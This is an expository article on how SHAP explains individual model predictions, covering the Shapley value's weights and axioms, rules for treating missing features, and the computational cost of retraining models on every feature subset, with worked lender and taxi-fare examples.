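# How SHAP stands in for missing features, and what exact retraining would cost

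## What the Shapley value needs from a model

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a method for explaining individual predictions of machine-learning models. The models take a list of features, the measured properties of one case, and return a number. Suppose a lender's model takes an applicant's income, existing debt and years in the current job, and returns a score of 0.70, while the average applicant scores 0.50. SHAP gives each feature a share of the 0.20 difference. A share can be negative, but the shares must add up to 0.20, for example 0.25 for income, −0.10 for debt and 0.05 for years in the job.

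The shares are easy to find with a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results, because a feature has the same effect whatever the others are. Tree ensembles and neural networks lack this property. A high income may raise the score a lot for an applicant with heavy debts and hardly at all for one with none, so income's contribution depends on which other features one has already taken into account. SHAP averages that contribution over all the possibilities. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the formula for this average in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. He later described a player's value as the "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random" in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967).

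### The formula and its weights

Let $N=\{1,\dots,n\}$ be the set of features and $S$ any subset of it, including the empty set $\varnothing$ and $N$ itself. (Game theorists call the features players and the subset a coalition.) A value function $v$ assigns a number $v(S)$ to every subset. For a model, $v(S)$ stands for the prediction when only the features in $S$ are known. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is then

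$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracketed term is the change in $v$ when feature $i$ joins the subset $S$. The sum runs over every subset that leaves $i$ out, $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$, and the exclamation mark means factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, and 0! = 1 by convention).

The fraction in front is the probability that, when the features arrive one at a time in a random order, the features that arrive before $i$ are exactly the members of $S$. The members of $S$ can arrive in any of $|S|!$ orders before $i$, and the other $n-|S|-1$ features can arrive in any of $(n-|S|-1)!$ orders after it. Multiplying these counts and dividing by the $n!$ equally likely orders gives the weight. With three features, the empty subset has weight 0! × 2!/3! = 1/3, each of the two one-feature subsets has weight 1! ×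 1!/3! = 1/6, and the two-feature subset has weight 2! × 0!/3! = 1/3. The four weights add up to 1.

Lecture slides from Umeå University (2024) use the example of Amy, Bob and Claire, who live in the same direction and share a taxi. Alone, Amy would pay 6 dollars, Bob 12 and Claire 42, and any group pays the fare of whoever lives farthest away. Claire adds 42 dollars to the fare if the taxi is empty, 36 if Amy is in it, 30 if Bob is, and 30 if both are. Her share is 42/3 + 36/6 + 30/6 + 30/3 = 35 dollars. The same calculation gives Bob 5 dollars and Amy 2, and the three shares add up to the 42-dollar fare.

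### Four axioms

The case for these weights is a uniqueness theorem, which shows that only the Shapley value satisfies four conditions at once. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) lists those conditions among the Shapley value's properties.

- Efficiency: the shares add up to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$, the difference between knowing everything and knowing nothing.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every subset get the same share.
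- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any subset gets zero.
- Additivity: if $v$ is the sum of two value functions, each feature's share is the sum of its shares under the two. Friends who share two taxi rides owe the same whether they settle after each ride or once at the end.

Sources group the axioms differently. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry gives Shapley's original three, which include the dummy condition as part of efficiency. Lundberg and Lee use another set, in which "local accuracy" corresponds to efficiency. Their "consistency" axiom requires that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, that feature's share does not fall.

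Symmetry, dummy and additivity alone do not determine the Shapley value. The Banzhaf value also satisfies them, but it gives all four subsets in the taxi example a weight of 1/4. Amy then pays 1.50 dollars, Bob 4.50 and Claire 34.50, which is 1.50 less than the fare. Efficiency alone does not determine the Shapley value either. If everyone pays what they add in the fixed order Amy, Bob, Claire, the shares are 6, 6 and 30 dollars, which cover the fare but depend on the order chosen.

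### Coding features as on or off

To apply the formula to a model, Lundberg and Lee write each subset as a vector $z'$ of ones and zeros, with 1 for a feature that is present and 0 for one that is not. For the lender's model, (1, 0, 1) means that income and years in the job are known and debt is missing. The explanation itself is a linear function of these switches,

$$g(z')=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i z'_i,$$

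where $\phi_0$ is the value with every feature off. With every switch on, $g$ equals the model's actual prediction.

A model trained on incomes and debts can't use a vector of 0s and 1s directly, so a mapping, $h_x$, converts $z'$ into an input the model accepts. The mapping depends on $x$ because a 1 gives a feature its value in $x$. The meaning of 0 varies by method. LIME, an earlier technique that fits a simple linear model around one prediction, represents a text by its word counts, where 1 restores a word's original count and 0 sets it to zero. For images, LIME divides the picture into patches, and 0 replaces a patch with an average of the neighbouring pixels. In Shapley regression values, an older method for linear models, 0 means training a new model without the feature.

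Lundberg and Lee also require a property that they call missingness. Let $x'$ be the code of the input whose prediction SHAP is to explain. Missingness requires that $\phi_i=0$ whenever $x'_i=0$, so a feature already absent from the input gets no credit. The sum for $g(x')$ multiplies that $\phi_i$ by zero, so any value would leave the total correct, and the property fixes it at zero. The loan applicant's three features are all on file, so $x'$ is (1, 1, 1) and the property never applies. Computing the share of income still requires the value of patterns such as (0, 1, 1), where the code has income switched off although the applicant has one. Despite its name, the missingness property does not determine what the model should return for such patterns. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) uses "missingness" for a different property, the dummy axiom,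 which concerns features that are present and make no difference.

### From a fitted model to a value function

In the taxi example, we knew every value of $v$ from the start, since anyone can look up the fare for any group of passengers. The lender's fitted model, the trained model whose prediction we want to explain, supplies far fewer of these values.

| Players or features present | Taxi fare (dollars) | Lender's score |
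|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | undefined |
| 1 | 6 | undefined |
| 2 | 12 | undefined |
| 3 | 42 | undefined |
| 1 and 2 | 12 | undefined |
| 1 and 3 | 42 | undefined |
| 2 and 3 | 42 | undefined |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 42 | 0.70 |

The formula needs all $2^n$ values, but an ordinary model accepts only complete inputs, so it can fill in only the last row. With ten features, that is one value out of 1,024, and with thirty, one out of more than a billion. Even the 0.50 in the opening example came from assuming that we should predict the average when we know nothing about an applicant.

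Covert and colleagues define a subset function $F(x,S)$, which takes an input $x$ and a subset $S$ of the features and returns a prediction that does not depend on the features outside $S$. That is, if two inputs $x$ and $\tilde{x}$ have the same values on $S$, then $F(x,S)=F(\tilde{x},S)$. A subset function extends the fitted model $f$ if $F(x,N)=f(x)$, where $N$ is the set of all features. For a given input, setting $v(S)=F(x,S)$ provides the value for every subset that the Shapley formula requires.

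The definition does exclude some practices. Blurring part of an image fails it, because a blurred region still carries traces of what was there. LIME's treatment of tables fails too, since it draws the replacement for a removed value in a way that depends on that value. But the definition leaves an enormous amount open, as a case with two features shows. Let $f(x)=10$ and $v(\varnothing)=2$, so that there are 8 units to divide. The formula gives

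$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1\})-2\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[10-v(\{2\})\bigr]=4+\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1\})-v(\{2\})\bigr].$$

If $v(\{1\})$ and $v(\{2\})$ are equal, each feature gets 4. If $v(\{1\})=10$ and $v(\{2\})=2$, feature 1 gets all 8 and feature 2 gets nothing. Swapping the two values gives all 8 to feature 2. The fitted model is the same in every case, and all four axioms hold. The axioms determine the division for a given $v$, but not $v$ itself. Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness theorem includes this condition, since it holds "for a given simplified input mapping".

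A removal rule specifies how to make features missing, which determines $v$. Four rules matter most for SHAP. The retraining rule sets $v(S)$ to the prediction of a new model trained on the labels with only the features in $S$. The marginal rule uses the fitted model's average output when the missing features take their values from data rows drawn without regard to the known features. The conditional rule uses the fitted model's average output over the distribution of the missing features given the known ones. The baseline rule uses the fitted model's output with the missing features set to fixed reference values, such as zero or each feature's average.

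All four rules meet Covert and colleagues' definition, but the retraining rule does so only technically, because it agrees with the fitted model on the full set of features and takes every other value from a different model. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional rule, but the SHAP software uses the marginal rule by default.

The axioms are statements about $v$, so they can hold even when the corresponding statements about the model $f$ are false. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) gives an example of a model that squares one of its two inputs and does not use the other. Under the conditional rule, the unused input still gets half the credit, because its value alone identifies the row in the example's data, so it changes the average prediction as much as the used input does. This violates no axiom, because the unused input is a dummy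 in $f$ but not in $v$.

Researchers have tried to settle the choice of value function with further axioms, but their answers conflict. Sundararajan and Najmi want the axioms to hold for the model's own function, and they derive the baseline rule, with its own uniqueness result. Covert and colleagues start from a probability distribution over the data and argue that only the conditional rule is consistent with the ordinary laws of probability. Each argument is only as good as the extra requirement it starts from. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, go further and argue that Shapley's axioms, except efficiency, do little to justify a feature attribution, because "an allocation cannot correct a poorly chosen value function". They seem right that the justification depends mainly on the value function, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive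 Feature Attribution*, likewise say that this function is often the most consequential modelling choice. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) proposes another definition of the value function, meant to avoid known cases in which the existing ones give unsatisfactory results.

### Two separate approximations

To compute SHAP values, one must decide how to represent a missing feature and how many subsets to evaluate. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) sorts 24 algorithms by these two decisions, which are independent of each other. The first determines which Shapley values one is estimating, and the second determines how close the estimate gets to them.

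A model with ten features has 1,024 feature subsets. Setting missing features to zero and evaluating every subset leaves no sampling error, but the result may still be far from what retraining would give. If the model is instead retrained for only 100 of the subsets, the calculation follows the retraining rule, and the error comes from the 924 models that were never trained. A single $v(S)$ can also contain error. The baseline rule computes it exactly with one call to the model, but the marginal rule averages over a limited number of data rows, and the conditional rule requires estimating a distribution first. This counts as part of the removal rule's error, because evaluating more subsets does not reduce it.

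In practice, methods often make both approximations at once. Lundberg and Lee describe an older technique, Shapley sampling values, that averages over rows of the training data instead of retraining and evaluates only a sample of the differences in the formula. When its results differ from those of full retraining, either approximation could be the cause, and a longer run reduces only the sampling error.

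## Retraining the model on every subset of features

The most literal way to make a feature missing is to delete its column from the training data and train a new model. A model trained without applicants' debts doesn't take them as input, so it needs no substitute value for them. This method, the retraining rule, supplies all the scores that the lender's fitted model leaves undefined. For one applicant, the procedure has four steps.

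1. Choose a subset $S$ of the features.
2. Delete the other columns from the training data, keep all the rows and labels, and train a new model with the same learning algorithm.
3. Give the new model the applicant's values for the features in $S$, and record its prediction as $v(S)$.
4. Repeat for every subset, then put the recorded predictions into the Shapley formula.

In symbols, $v(S)=f_S(x_S)$, where $f_S$ is the model trained on the columns in $S$ and $x_S$ holds the applicant's values for them. Two of the $2^n$ values need no new training. The value for the full set of features comes from the model already fitted, and the value for the empty set is the average label, 0.50, which is the constant prediction with the smallest squared error.

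Suppose that the lender's models give the following predictions for our applicant.

| Columns in the training data | Prediction for the applicant |
|---|---|
| none | 0.50 |
| income | 0.74 |
| debt | 0.38 |
| years in the job | 0.54 |
| income and debt | 0.64 |
| income and years | 0.78 |
| debt and years | 0.44 |
| all three | 0.70 |

Income adds 0.24 when no other feature is known, 0.26 when debt is known, 0.24 when years in the job are known, and 0.26 when both are known. Its share is 0.24/3 + 0.26/6 + 0.24/6 + 0.26/3 = 0.25. The same calculation gives −0.10 for debt and 0.05 for years in the job, which are the shares from the opening example.

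Each row of the table comes from a different model, and these models can use the same feature differently. If people with high incomes tend to borrow more, a model trained on debt alone will treat a large debt partly as a sign of high income, while a model trained on both features can use income directly. The value $v(\{\text{debt}\})$ therefore reflects everything one can predict from debt, including what it indicates about the missing features.

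### From the fit of a regression to a single prediction

Lundberg and Lee call this procedure Shapley regression values and credit it to Lipovetsky and Conklin's *Analysis of regression in game theory approach* (2001). That paper aimed instead to measure how much each predictor matters in a linear regression as a whole, when the predictors overlap so much (multicollinearity) that the usual measures go wrong.

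In *Entropy Criterion In Logistic Regression And Shapley Value Of Predictors*, Lipovetsky (2006) defines the value function $v(S)$ as the $R^2$ of a linear regression on the predictors in $S$, which is the proportion of the variation in the outcome that the regression explains. His example uses 403 mortgage customers, who rated their bank on eight points and said whether they were satisfied overall. The regression on all eight ratings has an $R^2$ of 0.324, which the Shapley formula divides among the ratings. Feeling like a valued customer gets 0.077 and the timely posting of payments gets 0.021. An older way of dividing $R^2$ gave timely posting −0.010, which makes little sense as a share of explained variation.

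These shares describe all 403 customers together, and the calculation uses no individual customer's prediction. Lundberg and Lee are right that the method refits the regression for every subset, but their formula divides a prediction, whereas the original divides $R^2$. The same trained models could be used for both calculations by recording a different number from each, but the results mean different things. Adding a predictor to a least-squares regression can't lower its $R^2$ on the rows used for fitting, so Lipovetsky's shares are never negative. A large share for debt also would not show whether debt had raised or lowered this applicant's score.

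Grömping's *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition* (2007) traces Lipovetsky and Conklin's way of dividing $R^2$ to a 1980 textbook by Lindeman, Merenda and Gold, who averaged each predictor's contribution over all orders of adding the predictors. Grömping writes that Lipovetsky and Conklin "reinvented" this method from game theory. Chevan and Sutherland extended the principle to other kinds of regression in 1991, and a year later Stufken pointed out that their proposal was equivalent to the Shapley value.

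The first use of retraining to explain individual predictions is harder to date. A patent that Barry Feldman filed in 2001, *Method and system for using cooperative game theory*, bases the worth of a coalition on a submodel containing only its variables. It mentions both $R^2$ and a predicted value as quantities to divide. Strumbelj, Kononenko and Robnik-Sikonja (2009), in *Explaining instance classifications with interactions of subsets of feature values*, turned retraining into a method for explaining classifiers, models that give each possible class a score or probability. They retrained the classifier on each subset, classified the same instance again, and subtracted the prediction made with no features. They applied the method to cancer records from Ljubljana, which had 13 features and therefore 8,192 subsets.

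### The cost of $2^n$ trainings

Every additional feature doubles the number of subsets. If one training takes a minute, the totals are as follows.

| Features | Subsets | One machine | 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 17 hours | about a minute |
| 15 | 32,768 | 23 days | 33 minutes |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2 years | 17 hours |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 2,000 years | 2 years |

The training runs are independent, so they are easy to spread over many machines, but a thousand machines allow only ten more features in the same time. Smaller subsets may also train faster, but that helps even less. The average subset contains half the features, so if training time is proportional to the number of columns, the true totals are half those in the table, which allows one more feature in the same time.

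A small regression trains in much less than a minute and a large neural network takes much longer, but the training time per model affects the total less than the number of features does. One of the data sets in Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, has 279 features. Retraining on every subset of them would require about $10^{84}$ models, which is impossible at any plausible training time.

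### One set of models for every instance

Retraining takes a lot of computation, but it only has to be done once. The models trained for our applicant can be reused for every other applicant, because the choice of columns does not depend on whose prediction we want to explain. With ten features, the second explanation requires 1,024 predictions and no training. Methods that keep the fitted model and fill the gaps with substitute values avoid this retraining, but they must run the fitted model many times for each new explanation.

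*A new perspective on Shapley values, part II*, a blog post from around 2020, compares the estimated time for retraining on every subset of features with the time for KernelExplainer, the general-purpose tool in the SHAP software. The post uses an isolation forest, a model that flags unusual records and trains quickly, on 100,000 credit-card transactions with 15 features. On an old laptop, training took 8 seconds and predicting all the rows took another 8. Repeating both steps for all 32,768 subsets would therefore take about 146 hours and explain every transaction. KernelExplainer took 18 seconds to explain one transaction, so all 100,000 would take 500 hours. Both totals are projections, since neither calculation was run to the end.

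On those figures, retraining becomes faster overall after about 29,000 explanations. The author thinks 50 hours is a better estimate for retraining, because most subsets have fewer than 15 columns, which would lower the threshold to 10,000. But KernelExplainer evaluates a sample of about 2,000 subsets by default, while the retraining figure covers all 32,768. If KernelExplainer also evaluated every subset, each explanation would take nearly five minutes, and retraining would be faster overall after fewer than 2,000 explanations. For the tree models that SHAP's specialised tools support, the author expects those tools to always be faster than retraining.

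Reusing the subset models to explain predictions for future applicants requires storing them, and a million models of one megabyte each fill a terabyte. If all the applicants are already on file, the lender can record each model's predictions for them and then delete the model. When the lender updates its fitted model with new data, the old subset models no longer correspond to it, so the lender has to start the whole calculation again.

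### Why Štrumbelj and Kononenko gave it up

For Štrumbelj and Kononenko, the computational advantage of retraining was that each $v(S)$ required only one training and one prediction. Their alternative was to average the fitted classifier's output over every combination of values that the missing features could take. If ten features have five possible values each and three of them are known, this requires $5^7=78{,}125$ predictions for a single $v(S)$.

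They nevertheless abandoned retraining in 2010. It still requires a model for each of exponentially many subsets, ties the explanation to the learning algorithm, and needs the original classifier's training data. They wanted a method that works on any classifier using only its inputs and outputs. Their replacement keeps the fitted model, fills in missing features with randomly drawn values, and samples the orders in which features are added.

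Retraining requires the training data and code, which many people who need explanations don't have. A bank that buys credit scores from another company can query the model but has neither. Even a company that trained its own model may have had to delete old training data under privacy rules.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko argue that an explanation should show what the model has learned, whether or not it is correct. They trained a neural network on data in which no feature was related to the label and let it overfit, so it learned accidental patterns in the training rows. Retraining is badly suited to explaining such a network, because the network trained on each smaller subset of features has accidental patterns of its own. The blog post similarly recommends retraining for questions about a dataset and a type of model, and ordinary SHAP for questions about one trained model.

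### Settings and random variation

Most learning algorithms have settings that someone must choose before training, such as the depth of the trees or the strength of a penalty on large coefficients. Good settings for thirty features may be poor for two. If we keep the original settings, a drop in performance may come partly from the missing feature and partly from the unsuitable settings. Searching for new settings on each subset avoids this but takes much longer. With ten features, trying 20 combinations of settings on each of the 1,024 subsets raises the total training time from 17 hours to two weeks.

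Retraining also adds random error, because many algorithms start from random parameters or use random samples of the rows. Two runs on the same columns can therefore give the same applicant different scores. Suppose that each training run shifts the prediction by an independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, except for the empty subset, which needs no training. A feature with no effect will then get a random share instead of zero. Each $v(S)$ enters the Shapley formula once, so the variance of that share is $\sigma^2$ times the sum of the squared weights of the nonempty subsets. The standard deviation is two thirds of $\sigma$ with three features and about a fifth of $\sigma$ with ten. The typical share is also smaller with ten features, so the error shrinks less relative to the shares.

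Training four times on each subset and averaging the results would halve the error but take four times as much computation. Fixing the random seed, the number from which the algorithm generates its random choices, makes the result repeatable, but the result still depends on which seed was chosen. *A new perspective on Shapley values, part II* fixes the seed for another reason. Its code retrains the full model along with all the others, and with a different seed the shares would add up to a slightly different prediction from the one being explained.

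Overfitting can give an irrelevant feature credit even when the training algorithm involves no randomness. The blog post demonstrates this with 10,000 artificial rows and three features: one that predicts the label, a noisy copy of it, and pure noise. The author trained XGBoost, a tree-ensemble method, on every subset of features and compared the resulting shares with ordinary SHAP values from one model trained on all three. The noise feature got more credit under retraining. When the useful features are missing, the trees use the noise feature to fit the random part of the labels. Because the author explained the same rows used for training, adding the noise feature moves a row's prediction towards that row's own label, and the formula credits the feature with the movement. Explaining rows held back from training would stop this label leak, although the models would still have learned patterns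 that aren't there.

### Leaving out one feature at a time

The form of retraining that takes the least compute is leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO (covariate is a statistician's word for a feature). It trains the full model, then one more model for each of the $n$ features with that feature left out, for a total of $n+1$ trainings. With thirty features and one minute per training, it takes about half an hour. Both Grömping and Lipovetsky cite a 1968 article by Darlington for the difference in $R^2$ between the full model and the model without a given feature, which Grömping calls the feature's "usefulness".

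For a single prediction, the LOCO score of feature $i$ is $v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})$. This is the last difference in the Shapley formula, where it has a weight of $1/n$, and LOCO drops all the others. Our loan applicant's scores would be 0.26 for income, −0.08 for debt and 0.06 for years in the job. These are close to the Shapley values here, but they add up to 0.24, while the difference to explain is 0.20.

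Redundant features cause a much more serious error. Štrumbelj and Kononenko illustrate it with the logical expression "1 OR 1", which is true if at least one of its two inputs is 1. They aimed the example at methods that vary one input of a fitted model at a time, but it applies equally to retraining. A model trained on the four possible pairs of inputs, with the first input removed, still learns that the result is 1 whenever the second input is 1. Removing either input therefore leaves the prediction at 1, so LOCO gives both a score of zero, although together they raise the prediction from 3/4 to 1. The Shapley formula averages that zero with the 1/4 an input adds when the model has no other inputs, so each input gets 1/8.

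Near-copies are enough to produce the effect. In the blog post's artificial data, the first feature alone gives a linear regression an $R^2$ of 0.50, its noisy copy alone gives 0.48, and the two together give 0.50 (these values follow from how the data were generated). LOCO gives the first feature 0.02 and the copy 0, so it attributes almost none of the explained variation to either feature. The Shapley values are 0.26 and 0.24. LOCO is still correct for the narrower question of how much one would lose by no longer collecting a feature while keeping the rest.

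### Training on some of the subsets

Between $n+1$ trainings and $2^n$ there are many compromises. Lipovetsky proposes starting with the small subsets and stopping when the shares settle down. He rewrites the Shapley value as a sum over subset sizes. His version is for $R^2$, but it holds for any value function:

$$\phi_i=\frac{v(N)-v(\varnothing)}{n}+\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\frac{\bar v_{k,i}-\bar v_k}{n-k}.$$

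Here $\bar v_k$ is the average of $v$ over all subsets of $k$ features, and $\bar v_{k,i}$ is the average over those that include feature $i$. Each feature starts with an equal share of the total. For each size $k$, feature $i$'s share then rises if $\bar v_{k,i}$ is above $\bar v_k$ and falls if it is below. The adjustments at each size sum to zero across features, so the shares add up to the total no matter how many sizes are included.

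With 20 features, stopping after subsets of three takes 1,350 trainings, or less than a day at a minute each, but the shares may still be far from their final values. In the lender's example, the shares after the one-feature models are 0.16 for income, −0.02 for debt and 0.06 for years in the job. The two-feature models change them to 0.25, −0.10 and 0.05. The weight $1/(n-k)$ also grows with $k$, so the larger subsets left out can change the result substantially. In the worst case, the smallest subsets provide no information. Suppose a label is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and a third input is irrelevant. No single input helps to predict the label, so after the one-feature models all three inputs still have equal shares, including the irrelevant one. Shares that stay stable over the first few subset sizes are therefore weak evidence that larger subsets wouldn't change them.

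In 2020, Brian Williamson and Jean Feng introduced the Shapley Population Variable Importance Measure (SPVIM). Like Lipovetsky's method, it takes a measure of how well a model predicts over a whole population, such as $R^2$, and divides it among the features, so each feature gets one importance value. But SPVIM trains on a random sample of subsets of all sizes, and the number of subsets is proportional to the number of rows in the data. Williamson and Feng show that this is enough for the estimate to converge at the best possible rate, and they derive confidence intervals that account for both the limited data and the unevaluated subsets. With 10,000 rows and 10,000 subsets, training would take about a week at one minute per subset. That is feasible for a study of which measurements matter across a hospital's patients, but SPVIM doesn't explain predictions for individual patients.

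### Cheaper refits for linear regression

One can also reduce the computation each training needs. Bell, Devanathan and Boyd (2024), in *Efficient Shapley performance attribution for least-squares regression*, do this for linear regression, where many subset models share most of their arithmetic. They first use a standard matrix operation, the QR factorisation, to compress a table of $N$ rows and $n$ features into one of $n$ rows that gives exactly the same coefficients for every subset. They then add the features in some order, and a single further factorisation gives the coefficients of all $n$ models in that sequence, one for each addition.

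With 100,000 rows and 100 features, one such sequence took 67 milliseconds, about 500 times faster than the 33 seconds needed to fit every model from the original data. A larger test with a million rows and 1,000 features took just over four minutes on four graphics processors. Both tests used a sample of the possible orders, because $2^{100}$ subsets are too many to handle even with a shortcut.

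For smaller problems, compression alone can make it feasible to retrain on every subset. Fitting a regression to a compressed table of 20 features takes on the order of $20^3=8{,}000$ arithmetic operations, so fitting all the million or so subsets takes about eight billion, which a laptop can do in seconds or minutes. For 30 features, the total is about $3\times10^{13}$ operations, or some hours of work. The number of models is the same as in the table of costs above, but each one takes far less than a minute.

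Bell and colleagues divide $R^2$ on held-out data and describe dividing a single prediction, as SHAP does, as a very different task. Their shortcuts would also work for that task, because they produce the coefficients of each subset model, and multiplying these by an applicant's values gives $v(S)$. The method extends to ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients, but not to tree ensembles or neural networks. Their training has no comparable compressed form, so each new subset still requires a full training run.

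## Switching features off in the trained model

SHAP avoids retraining by giving the fitted model a complete input, with substitute values in place of the missing features. Every number in the explanation therefore comes from the model in use, but also depends on the substitute values.

### From a conditional expectation to a single substitute

Since the fitted model has no output $f(x_S)$ for an input with gaps, Lundberg and Lee replace that output with an average and then simplify the average twice:

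$$f(x_S)\;\to\;E[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]\;\approx\;E[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})]\;\approx\;f(x_S,E[X_{\bar S}]).$$

Here $X$ is a randomly chosen applicant, $\bar S$ is the set of missing features, and $E$ means the average. The three averages are the conditional rule, the marginal rule, and the baseline rule with each missing feature set to its mean.

A small example shows how far apart they can be. Suppose a lender has records of four applicants. Two earn $20,000 and have debts of $0 and $10,000, and two earn $80,000 and have debts of $30,000 and $40,000. A new applicant earns $80,000, and we want the value for the subset that contains only income. At that income, the fitted model's score falls as debt rises.

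| Debt (dollars) | Score at an income of 80,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 0.86 |
| 20,000 | 0.78 |
| 30,000 | 0.66 |
| 40,000 | 0.50 |

The conditional rule averages over the debts of people who earn 80,000, which gives (0.66 + 0.50)/2 = 0.58. The marginal rule averages over all four recorded debts and gives (0.90 + 0.86 + 0.66 + 0.50)/4 = 0.73. Setting debt to its mean of 20,000 gives 0.78.

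SHAP uses a conditional average in place of a prediction with missing features, which assumes that averaging over the possible values of those features is a fair way to represent not knowing them. There is no true $f(x_S)$ to check this against. However, if the fitted model returns the true average label for every complete input, the conditional average matches what a model perfectly retrained on only the known features would predict.

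The marginal rule also assumes that the missing features have the same distribution whatever the known values are, and it is exact when they do. For this to hold for every subset, all the features must be independent of one another. They are not independent in the example, where high earners have larger debts. The marginal rule gives our applicant the small debts of low earners half the time, which raises the value from 0.58 to 0.73.

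Using the mean assumes that the model is linear, which guarantees that the average output equals the output at the average input. Here the score falls faster at higher debts, so the score at the average debt is higher than the average score. Linearity isn't strictly necessary, because using the mean also introduces no error at this step when a model multiplies two independent features.

Lundberg and Lee describe feature independence and model linearity as optional simplifications, but some methods need both. They show that DeepLIFT, a technique for neural networks that compares each input with a reference value, approximates SHAP values if the reference is the mean, the features are independent and the network is linear. Deep networks are useful largely because they are not linear, so the linearity assumption is false for them.

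### The exact answer for a linear model

For a linear model, the marginal rule has a simple solution. Let $f(x)=b+\sum_j w_jx_j$, and let $\mu_j$ be the mean of feature $j$ in the background data. The marginal rule leaves the known features alone and replaces each missing one by its mean:

$$v(S)=b+\sum_{j\in S}w_jx_j+\sum_{j\notin S}w_j\mu_j.$$

Adding feature $i$ to $S$ changes one term, from $w_i\mu_i$ to $w_ix_i$. The change is the same for every $S$, so averaging over subsets does nothing to it, and

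$$\phi_i=w_i(x_i-\mu_i).$$

A feature's share is its coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. Suppose the lender's model adds 0.01 to the score for every 1,000 dollars of income, subtracts 0.005 for every 1,000 dollars of debt, adds 0.01 for every year in the job, and has an intercept $b$ of 0.11. Our applicant earns 65,000 dollars, owes 30,000 and has been in the job for nine years, against averages of 40,000, 10,000 and four years. The shares are 0.01 × 25 = 0.25, −0.005 × 20 = −0.10 and 0.01 × 5 = 0.05, as in the opening example.

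Lundberg and Lee give the same formula for the shares but set the starting value $\phi_0$ to the intercept $b$. This must be a slip, because it breaks their requirement that the explanation add up to the prediction. Adding the three shares to 0.11 gives 0.31 instead of 0.70. The correct starting value is the average prediction, $b+\sum_j w_j\mu_j$, which is 0.50 here. The intercept equals the average prediction if every feature has a mean of zero. In the linear model of diabetes progression that Sundararajan and Najmi fitted, for example, the intercept is 154.15, close to the average outcome in the data.

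With a linear model, the marginal rule and a baseline at the means give the same shares even when the features are correlated, because the derivation doesn't assume independence. If the features are independent, the conditional rule gives those shares too.

### Pasting in values from background rows

Other models rarely have such a formula, so the software has to run them. It computes the marginal rule's value for one subset in these steps.

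1. Copy a row from the background data.
2. Overwrite the features in $S$ with the applicant's own values, and keep the row's values for the others.
3. Run the fitted model on the resulting row.
4. Repeat for every background row and average the outputs.

If the background data has $m$ rows $x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(m)}$, the result is

$$v(S)=\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}f\bigl(x_S,x^{(k)}_{\bar S}\bigr).$$

The software takes all the missing values in a pasted row from the same person. If debt and years in the job are both missing, it pastes in one person's debt together with that person's years. This preserves the relationship between the missing features but breaks their relationship with the known ones.

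A stricter version of the independence assumption draws each missing value from a separately chosen row. Covert and colleagues note that Quantitative Input Influence, an earlier method based on the Shapley value, removes features this way. Sundararajan and Najmi use a two-feature model to show that the results differ. Both features are 0 in half the rows and 1 in the other half, and the model multiplies them. Drawing whole rows gives an average output of 0.5, but drawing each value separately produces two ones only a quarter of the time, so the average is 0.25. The model outputs 1 for an input of two ones, and the features' shares add up to the difference between that output and the average, which is 0.5 with whole rows and 0.75 with separate draws.

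Each subset needs one run of the model per background row. With 1,000 subsets and 100 rows, a single explanation takes 100,000 runs. If each run takes a millisecond, that is 100 seconds, and explaining 10,000 applicants takes more than 11 days on one machine. Using 100,000 training rows as the background would raise the time for one applicant to about 28 hours. A fixed baseline is a background of one row, so it needs only 1,000 runs, or one second.

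### How many background rows, and which ones

To save computing time, people usually use a sample of the data as the background, and the sample affects the answer. In the linear model above, the background affects the income share only through its average income. If incomes have a standard deviation of 20,000 dollars, the average of 100 randomly drawn incomes has a standard error of 2,000 dollars, which gives the income share a standard error of 0.02. Two analysts with different samples of that size could easily report 0.23 and 0.27 for the same applicant and model. The share's standard error is 0.06 with 10 rows and 0.002 with 10,000.

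The same square-root rule applies to nonlinear models. Chen and colleagues point out that the marginal rule's Shapley values are averages of baseline Shapley values, one set for each background row. This follows from the additivity axiom, since the marginal value function is an average of baseline value functions. So a share computed from 100 random rows is the average of 100 shares, one from each row, and its standard error is a tenth of their standard deviation.

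Chen and colleagues recommend drawing rows uniformly at random when the background can be large. For a small background, they suggest k-means clustering, which groups similar rows and uses the centre of each group, so that a few rows cover more of the data. But because each centre is an average, it may describe a person who couldn't exist, such as someone with 0.3 of a mortgage.

Drawing more rows reduces the sampling error, but someone still has to choose which population to draw them from. Suppose the lender compares our applicant only with people whose loans it approved, who earn 60,000 dollars on average but have the same average debt and years in the job as everyone else. The income share falls from 0.25 to 0.05, and the three shares now add up to zero because the average approved applicant scores 0.70, the same as ours. Both explanations are correct. The first explains why this applicant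 scores higher than applicants in general, and the second explains how the applicant compares with approved ones. Chen and colleagues give a medical example, in which using older men as the background makes the explanation of an older man's risk of death a comparison with that group. Readers who don't know the background data can't tell which comparison the shares describe.

### One expression, several answers

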